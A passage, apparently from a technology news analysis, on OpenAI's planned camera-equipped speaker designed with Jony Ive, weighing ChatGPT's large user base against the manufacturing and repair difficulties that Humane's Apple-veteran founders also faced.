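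He still called the billion users "an investment", because OpenAI can introduce them to agents gradually. For example, ChatGPT could suggest connecting a calendar when someone asks about a meeting. Someone who already lets ChatGPT manage their calendar and email would find a speaker more useful from the first day, and would lose more by switching to Gemini.

The Next Web says few rivals can match the combination of ChatGPT's audience and Ive. Ive's record is exceptional, and many of OpenAI's hardware staff helped make Apple products that sold in the tens of millions. However, Humane's founders were Apple veterans too, and one had worked on the original iPhone's interface. Like Ive's team, they left behind the factories, shops and repair centers that had supported their work at Apple. OpenAI's only hardware on sale so far is the Codex Micro keypad. A speaker with a camera, a battery and moving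 parts will be far harder to build by the million, and OpenAI will have to fix the ones that break.
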